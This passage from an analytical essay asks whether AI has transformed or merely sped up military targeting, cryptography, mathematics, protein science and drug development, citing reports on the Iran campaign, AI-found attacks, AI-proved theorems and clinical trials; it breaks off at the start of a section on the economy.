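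The military now also uses language models for planning. Maven includes Anthropic's model Claude. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how, at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, the military had an AI system build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Pentagon users consumed 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day around the time of the Iran campaign.

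AI also guides some drones during the last part of their flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot. The pilot picks the target, and terminal guidance software steers the drone to it even if the link fails. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. If a drone costs $500 without the module and 15 percent reach their target, each arrival costs about $3,300. If adding the module raises the share to 75 percent, each drone costs $800 but each arrival costs about $1,070.

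A threefold saving is a large efficiency gain, though Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise, so the saving per hit may be smaller. He also says that American weapons have used similar guidance for decades. The change is that such guidance now costs less, so more drones can carry it.

None of this makes a drone an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also distinguishes this kind of guidance from decisions about what to attack. Some weapons come closer to autonomy. In The Cipher Brief's *The Global Race to Produce AI-Driven War Machines*, Philip Breedlove, a retired general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, describes weapons that people launch into a chosen area and that then kill whatever they recognise as a target. But Steckler writes that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one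 pilot, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026).

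Maven could handle far more than that. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, on how AI changed the number of targets staff could process.

| Measure | Targets per day |
|---|---|
| Processed before computer vision | Under 100 |
| Processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed with computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |
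| Struck on the first day | Over 1,000 |
| Struck on average over 38 days | About 340 |

On average, US forces struck about 7 percent as many targets a day as the system could process. Something other than processing capacity must have limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. At the old rate, staff would have processed fewer than 3,800 targets in 38 days, so AI may well have made a campaign of this size possible. It probably does not account for all of the difference, since planners normally prepare long target lists before a war.

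The pace of 340 targets a day was high by recent standards. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes, counts about 75 targets a day in Israel's 12-day campaign against Iran in 2025. The United States reported just over 3,000 targets in the first six months of its war against Islamic State, or about 16 a day, though it was fighting a much smaller enemy. But in 1991 coalition aircraft made roughly 40,000 strikes on Iraq and its forces in 43 days, over 900 a day, without anything like Maven. The comparison is loose because several strikes could hit one target, but it is still hard to describe 340 targets a day as a break with the past.

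### What the campaign achieved

Officials gave the most favourable assessments. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with a role in strikes "across the entire battle space". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI helped commanders process information and decide faster, according to Defence Industry Europe. The White House announced in an April release that the operation "crushes Iranian threat" as a ceasefire took hold.

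The best argument that AI changed more than the pace comes from an unnamed source quoted by the Washington Post, according to Hvylya. The source said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", which reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If that is true, the speed matters because an attacker who plans quickly enough can destroy a missile launcher before its crew fires or moves it. Palantir's chief executive goes further, claiming that shortening the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

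Outsiders have little evidence for checking these claims. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war. The official figures on AI count targets and tokens, which measure how much work people did with the system rather than what it achieved. Figures on how many launchers US forces destroyed before the launchers could fire, compared with an earlier campaign, would be much better evidence.

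Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but produced neither strategic success nor a change in how America fights. He likens the number of targets to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) judges that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help.

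The lack of strategic success is weak evidence about AI, because bombing often failed to make governments give in long before AI, and even a perfect targeting system might have produced the same political result. Steckler's other finding, that America fights as it did before, is stronger evidence that AI has so far made existing methods more efficient. Crewed aircraft and missiles struck a long list of fixed and mobile targets, as in earlier campaigns, but the list grew faster.

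Even the Pentagon's AI strategy describes the larger change as still to come. It says AI will redefine military affairs "over the next decade" and that this will take more than adding AI to existing ways of working.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an investigation, still under way at the time, had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the building had previously been a military complex.

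That history makes an outdated target record a likely explanation. If a database listed the building as military, the strike would have hit a school even with perfect image recognition. This remains an inference, because a formal investigation was still open in August and it is unclear whether Maven proposed the target.

Faster target proposals leave people with more to check, whatever caused the speedup. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to confirm that a building is still in military use. Checking 100 targets a day takes 50 hours of work, or about six eight-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 takes 2,500 hours, or more than 300 shifts. If the command still had only 50 hours of staff time a day, each target would get 36 seconds. AI might help with the checking too, for example by comparing a target's record with recent images, but then someone has to decide how far to trust it.

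*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) starts from the idea that the Western alliance has drawn its strength from moral legitimacy. If so, an error like Minab can harm a country more than the extra strikes helped it, and a count of targets would not show that harm.

### Eight barriers, and which of them a major war would remove

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to explain why the US military adopts AI slowly. He groups the barriers into eight kinds and asks what would happen to each in an all-out war with a country such as China.

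| Barrier | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image recognition is about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with unsuitable Shadow drones until 2025 | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones and delivered hundreds on time | Mostly removed |
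| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first to go |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers need Chinese batteries and rare earths | Higher output, but the same missing parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout unmanned helicopter needed six years from first flight to clearance | Much faster, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI software update while fighting the Houthis in 2024 | Still slow and complex |
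| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Mostly remains, unless war becomes far larger and faster |

War would do most to lower barriers that come from rules and habits. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But building missing factories and training units would still take time. The United States agreed in May 2023 to F-16 fighters for Ukraine, but the first jets did not arrive until August 2024. Steckler concludes that a major war might end before the US military could finish adapting.

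The Shadow case is the most revealing example, partly because Steckler served in a squadron that took part. Army aviators already had a successful model from Iraq, where teams of helicopters and drones had tried new methods together. In 2014 the Army instead treated the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches handled easily, so some units deployed without theirs. The Army kept publishing papers praising the pairing even after it announced the programme's end.

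Steckler's evidence has limits. He chose drones because they are among the hardest cases, and he says that software is easier to build and spread. Maven, for example, reached many military staffs without new factories. Hardware can also be fielded quickly. The small company SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and US forces were using it in combat within a year. The barriers he describes are good reasons to expect delay, as Ding and Dafoe do for broad technologies in general, but they do not show how long it will last.

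### What RAND expects if AI removes the human limit

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, consider what would happen if human brainpower no longer limited what armed forces could do. They examine four contests common to most kinds of fighting. ScienceBlog describes their reasoning in *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*.

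AI is expected to favour quantity over quality in warfare. Pilots are expensive and slow to train, and a crewed aircraft needs a cockpit, an ejection seat and life support. An air force could store uncrewed aircraft for years, like missiles, and accept losing them.

The RAND team thinks AI may help hiders as much as finders, although many people expect it to expose everything on the battlefield. Software could direct swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The team argues partly that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people often find good approximate answers to such problems. The better argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. Biddle's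 modern system depends on soldiers being able to hide, so it could survive very capable AI if the RAND team is right.

The researchers expect AI to have little effect on the balance between central and decentralized command. Many Western armies use mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it. AI would make both levels more capable, but headquarters and forward units would each still know things the other did not. This assumes that the links between them are slow or that the enemy can jam them, which seems reasonable given the experience of Ukraine.

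In cyber conflict, an attacker now needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to protect everything. The team expects AI to help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws. That would take time, since old software stays in use for years, and AI security tools would themselves become targets.

Heitzenrater and colleagues recommend that the US military use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They expect forces that only add AI to existing methods to lose to forces that rethink their methods. Krepinevich wrote something similar about tanks.

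### 950 drones against 300 jets

The argument for quantity rests on Lanchester's model of aimed fire, known as the square law, in which strength is quality times the square of numbers. ScienceBlog's example sets 300 very good jets against 950 simple drones, with each jet nine times as effective as a drone:

- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, so the model predicts that the drones win with about 304 surviving. The side with drones would lose about 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

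The drones may also be cheaper in total. The RAND team estimates that a Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost about two thirds as much as the jets. But the jets in ScienceBlog's version are autonomous too, so they wouldn't need a cockpit or a pilot either, and the price gap might be smaller. The drones are cheaper in total as long as a jet costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a drone.

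The result depends heavily on the assumptions, above all that every drone can find a jet and shoot at it from the start. If the drones instead arrive in three equal waves, and the jets destroy each wave before the next one comes, then by the same law the jets destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 62 aircraft. Jets that could see and shoot from beyond the drones' range would do better still, because the drones could not shoot back until they got within range.

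A different law of combat would also reverse the result. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire between two isolated forces without reinforcements. For indirect fire, in which gunners fire into an area without aiming at individual targets, it gives a linear law, because a bigger force also gives the enemy more to hit. Under the linear law, strength is quality times number, and the jets win by 2,700 to 950. Real air combat probably falls between the two laws.

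The third assumption is the ninefold limit on quality, which the RAND team bases on two aircraft from 1945. Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, and the team suggests that no side could expect a much larger advantage over a sophisticated opponent. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for a limit, and a slightly higher ratio would change the example's result, since jets just over ten times as good as the drones would be enough to beat 950 of them.

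The simple law favors the jets in one respect, because it assumes they never run out of missiles. Real fighters do, and each jet would have to shoot down more than three drones. The example is therefore a good argument that numbers can beat quality at an affordable price, but not a forecast that they will.

### Present use and the projected case

The six tests give different answers for what AI does now and for what the RAND team thinks it could do.

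| Test | AI in present use | RAND's projected case |
|---|---|---|
| Results | More targets than in recent campaigns, with no clear break in what bombing achieves | A break if cheap fleets beat advanced jets |
| Use | Little evidence, since only one side had Maven | Less need for human skill, more for good organisation |
| Adaptation | Drone guidance answers jamming, and troops answer with decoys | Hiders use AI as well as finders |
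| Old methods | Crewed aircraft still do most of the work | Small fleets of expensive aircraft could not compete |
| Reorganisation | Faster staff work inside the same structure | Necessary, and not yet under way on that scale |
| Bottleneck | Relaxed for proposing targets, but not for checking them | Relaxed for skill, but not for information |

Military AI today therefore looks like an efficiency gain. The main reason for doubt is the Iranian launchers. If fast planning stopped Iran from firing back, the results entry would need to change, but the evidence that it did may still be secret.

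The projected case would be a transformation, but it depends on machines not yet in service and battles not yet fought. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that large numbers of drones could restore the attacker's chances if commanders have a clear concept for using them. The chief executive of the Ukrainian company that sells the $300 guidance modules said in January 2026 that people overstate how far swarming has come, even though the company has an interest in promoting such technology.

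Reorganisation is probably the earliest sign of transformation that outsiders could see. In another RAND publication, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) call for coordinated changes to American doctrine, organisation and training. An air force that accepted the arithmetic of 950 against 300 would give up some of its crewed fighters to pay for drones. One of the most advanced American projects, Anduril's YFQ-44A, is an uncrewed wingman for fighters such as the F-35. It may prove very useful, but it keeps the crewed aircraft at the centre, as the Army did when it paired the Shadow with the Apache.

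## AI in mathematics and science

Mathematics is a better place than warfare to find out whether AI does more than speed up existing work, because the results are public and a computer can check many of the proofs line by line. Much of the evidence about military AI is secret, and nobody can rerun a war to see what AI contributed. Laboratory scientists use some of the same models as mathematicians, but they still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

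### What would count as a transformation

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists mostly do normal science. They share a paradigm, a set of past achievements that shows them which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Their work is to solve the puzzles it leaves. Occasionally, results that don't fit accumulate until scientists adopt a new paradigm, which changes the questions as well as the answers. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. After Antoine Lavoisier, they explained it as combination with oxygen, and accounting for the weight of every gas became a central part of their work.

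A field can produce results faster without changing its paradigm. Bornmann and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the number of scientific publications has doubled about every 17 years. Most of that growth has been normal science. If AI uses the same methods to solve puzzles sooner, that is an efficiency gain, however many it solves.

Kuhn's standard is too narrow on its own, though, because he wrote mainly about ideas. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about half a dozen revolutions in 500 years that began with new concepts and about twenty that began with new tools. Genome sequencing fits Dyson's account better than Kuhn's, since biologists kept their theory of heredity but could study things they could not study before. A field can therefore be transformed, in the sense used here, without abandoning its theories.

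Mathematicians rarely discard a proved theorem, so Kuhn's pattern fits mathematics badly. The closest equivalent to a paradigm shift would be a change in what mathematicians want from a proof.

### Two kinds of result in cryptography

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can find the two primes that multiply to make a very large number. In September 2026 the public record for factoring such a number was broken twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored a number with 862 binary digits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one with 896. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. An early report in Scientific American said that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but noted conflicting accounts from Cognition's agent, Devin.

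The best known algorithm for factoring numbers of this size dates from about 1990, so these results used old mathematics on newer hardware. The record rose from 768 bits in December 2009 to 829 bits in February 2020, or about 6 bits a year. At that pace it would have reached about 868 bits by September 2026 and 896 bits in 2031. Lu's number was therefore roughly on the old trend, and Weis's was between four and five years ahead of it. A trend based on two earlier records is crude, and much depends on who is willing to pay for the computing time. Still, getting a result a few years early with a known method is a good example of an efficiency gain.

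HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that could withstand a quantum computer, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of computing at list prices.

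The security of the cryptographic scheme HAWK depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not determined whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice. Claude Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would have restored the security but removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme.

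Faster hardware running the old attack would not have revealed that symmetry, so the new attack was more than an efficiency gain. But people had broken candidates late in such competitions before, including SIKE, which was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The clearer change is in who could do the work, since the researcher guiding Mythos was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

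The same model also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Mythos took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case for transformation. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs, among a given number of points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics.

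In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, shows whether such a map can be undone near a given point. The conjecture held that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, helped find a map in three dimensions whose determinant is always −2 but which sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone.

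The map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture can be checked in moments. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which gives a computer-checked proof, is dated the same day as the announcement. Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients had to equal zero at once, while each of the map's polynomials has at most 120 adjustable coefficients. A brute-force search would very probably have failed.

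Mathematicians soon explained the example in familiar terms. Most cubic polynomials are the product of three different linear factors, so multiplication sends three different pairs of a linear factor and a quadratic to the same cubic. Tao still calls one step a miracle because he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent of them and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 percent of those it tried. The paper gives a very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 in computing costs for each result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more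 results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Some problems still needed far more resources. In September OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related research with Alpöge, publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work. The dispute suggests that human ideas may still set the direction of research, and that a company with enough computing power can overtake the people who had those ideas.

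Later in October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time. According to *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the news site DoNews, three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture, which follows from local smoothing, in three dimensions. The model proved local smoothing, and with it Kakeya, in every dimension. The key to its proof was a newly constructed differential equation. The model found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

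### How the proof of 9/4 works

Matrix multiplication shows most clearly how new an AI's method can be. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The lowest achievable power, called the exponent, cannot be less than 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known upper limit only from about 2.376 to about 2.371.

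OpenAI's October proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, gets matrix products out of a cheaper operation, the multiplication of polynomials:

1. Two polynomials with a and b coefficients have a product with a + b − 1 coefficients. A computer can evaluate both at that many points, multiply the values in pairs and reconstruct the answer. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000.
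2. Multiplying a single number by a polynomial is the same as multiplying a number by a list of numbers, which is a tiny matrix product. The proof breaks large polynomial multiplications down into these tiny products. One of its rules gets three smaller multiplications out of a large one, where the straightforward approach gives two.
3. The pieces share one of their inputs, so they are not independent jobs. A new principle makes it possible to add up their value anyway. Value here measures how much matrix multiplication can be extracted from an operation.
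4. Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each has a scaled value of at least a^(4/3). The cost of 2a − 1 multiplications caps that value at (2a − 1)^(3/ω), where ω is the exponent. For large a, both can be true only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

Much of this was old. Polynomial interpolation goes back centuries, and Strassen developed the surrounding theory in the 1980s. But Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, credit the proof with "new ideas". Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, show how much the third step contributes by applying it to an object that Strassen studied in 1987. They get an upper limit of 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.321, which alone beats what decades of refining another method had achieved. People could have used the principle the model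 found at any time in almost forty years.

In November an OpenAI model proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. A faster algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks, which test whether all the items in a list are different, until they were smaller than a separate proof allows. Earlier lower limits had shown only that the work for n × n matrices must exceed a fixed multiple of n², which left open whether the exponent was above 2.

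This second proof is more radical because it overturned what many researchers believed. OpenAI's models also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had used as a premise to show that particular computing problems are hard. Losing such a shared premise is about as close as these results come to Kuhn's idea of a revolution. But by Kuhn's standard, the 9/4 proofs are normal science of exceptional quality, because mathematicians had posed both questions and would have accepted the same kind of answer from a person.

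### Checking is getting cheaper, understanding is not

Checking proofs used to be one of the slowest steps in mathematics. In 2013, the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which concerns writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages and had no computer-checked version until November 2026. Kakaes (2026), in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, describes how quickly this is changing. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 11 days. By November, they could do it in 30 hours. A start-up called Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

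Only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the others because of a sign error, and 14 needed repairs.

A correct proof can still be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the specialist Henry Yuen describes a paper in which the model explains routine material at length but introduces the crucial step as if it were obvious. He writes that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found a second discovery in the November paper that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. It was the first proof that a circuit for checking whether a list has repeated items must grow more than proportionally to the length of the list.

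The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that understanding mathematical results has practical value and is not only a matter of taste. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that AI could take over the understanding too, if people are happy to let it.

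Other researchers understood the 9/4 proof quickly. Within about five weeks, they had simplified it, extended it to every number system of the relevant kind and turned it into explicit algorithms. Amanov and colleagues proved that its ingredients could not give a limit below 9/4. But these researchers chose one of the most famous results in the collection, and there may not be enough specialists to do the same for hundreds of others.

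Universities and conferences have begun to reorganise because understanding is in short supply. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each person may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each one on video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

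The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 by November 2026. AI probably explains much of the increase, since Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science from the October release alone. The count does not show how many of the new submissions are good. The video is better evidence for the reorganisation test, because the committee now checks whether an author understands a proof, which it could once largely assume.

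OpenAI has also changed how it publishes. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. One conference and one company's publishing policy do not mean the field has been reorganised, but these changes came within months, whereas most factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor.

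### Proteins

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2022 its public database held more than 200 million predictions, about a thousand times as many structures as people had worked out by experiment since the 1970s.

Structural biologists kept doing experiments after AlphaFold's release. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared predictions with experimental data. Even AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had about twice the error of good experimental structures, and about one in ten of these had errors too large for detailed work such as drug design.

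AlphaFold's predictions made many experiments easier. An X-ray measurement of a protein crystal records only part of the information needed to reconstruct the protein's shape. Researchers used to fill in the rest from a similar known protein or from further experiments, and now they can often start from a prediction. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind cited in November 2025, found that AlphaFold users submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures than comparable researchers, and that their structures were more likely to be unlike known ones. Productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, so AlphaFold probably didn't cause all of the difference.

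For someone who studies one protein, AlphaFold is mostly an efficiency gain, but it also made a new kind of study possible. In 2023, Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues sorted the whole AlphaFold database into 2.3 million groups of similar shapes and found that 31 percent of the groups matched nothing biologists had described. They could not have done this with only the 200,000 structures determined by experiment.

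### Drugs in clinical trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 88 percent, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

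AI seems to help chemists design molecules that the body tolerates. But a well-tolerated molecule can still act on the wrong biological target, which is a common reason drugs fail in phase 2 trials.

Rentosertib is the best-known test of whether AI can choose targets too. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule, which is intended to treat a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients received the highest dose, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

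In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had met its goals in phase 3 trials. Its designers combined physics simulations with machine learning, but the drug acts on a target that biologists already knew well. Zasocitinib is therefore better evidence that AI can help improve a molecule than that AI can find new biology.

Analysis is now often the quickest part of research. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes how thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents proposed biological mechanisms, which scientists will take far longer to test.

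### More papers on fewer topics

The largest study of how AI has affected science as a whole found gains for individual scientists and a small loss for scientists as a group. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers. It used a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods, and checked the model's judgements against those of experts.

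| Measure | Difference associated with using AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received | 4.84 times as many |
| Age at becoming a project leader | 1.37 years younger |
| Range of topics studied | 4.63 percent narrower |
| Later researchers' engagement with one another | 22 percent lower |

Researchers measured the range of topics in scientific papers by placing similar papers close together in an abstract space and comparing how widely groups of papers were spread. Papers that used AI clustered in areas with plenty of data. This looks like faster normal science, in which researchers use AI on established problems and open up fewer new ones.

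The evidence has two main weaknesses. Ambitious scientists with good funding may adopt AI early and would have published more anyway, so AI probably did not cause the whole threefold difference. Most of the papers also predate capable language models, and the older methods needed large datasets, which drew people to fields that had them. OpenAI's October results, by contrast, covered most broad areas of mathematics. The narrowing was also small, at under 5 percent, though it could matter if it kept growing.

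Influential evidence in this area can turn out to be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that after a company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, they discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. Prominent economists praised the paper, partly because it seemed to measure the tool's results and not just its use. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The company was anonymous and nobody else could examine its records, so readers could not have caught the problem from the statistics alone.

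### What limits each field

The different effects of AI make most sense in terms of the slowest step in each field.

| Field | Main limit before AI | Main limit now | What AI has brought so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Finding proofs, then checking them | Understanding and choosing among results | The start of a transformation |
| Cryptography | Finding new attacks | Checking attacks that nobody can run | Some new ideas and some efficiency gains |
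| Structural biology | Determining shapes | Learning what proteins do in cells | A large efficiency gain and some new kinds of study |
| Drug development | Trials and approval | Trials and approval | Better molecules, with no clear gain in phase 2 |

Mathematics passes the results test easily. It also passes the adaptation test so far, since the most famous problems were solved after the easier ones. Most of the October results needed only one prompt, so the outcome depended mainly on who had the model. The result of the old-methods test is less clear. People can still prove important theorems without AI, but they can no longer count on proving them first, and the dispute over Navier–Stokes suggests that they know this. If understanding is now the limit, the speed-up formula predicts a modest gain in understood mathematics, even from an enormous supply of proofs.

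The pace of physical experiments often limits progress in the laboratory sciences. Robots and more funding could allow more experiments at once, but AI cannot make a mouse age faster. Biologists could skip some experiments if models predicted the results well enough, as AlphaFold did for some protein shapes. AlphaFold could do this partly because it learned from about 170,000 experimental structures that researchers had collected over decades. Few other questions in biology have comparable data.

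In drug development, the phase 2 success rate is the key measure of whether AI is transforming the field. Four successes among ten AI-designed drugs are compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 74 percent, so they cannot show whether AI has improved on the usual rate of about 40 percent. If 60 of the next 100 passed phase 2, that would be strong evidence that AI had started to get the biology right, though each would still need a phase 3 trial.

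## AI in the economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by a total of less than 1 percent over ten years, while other researchers think AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

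### Acemoglu's four numbers

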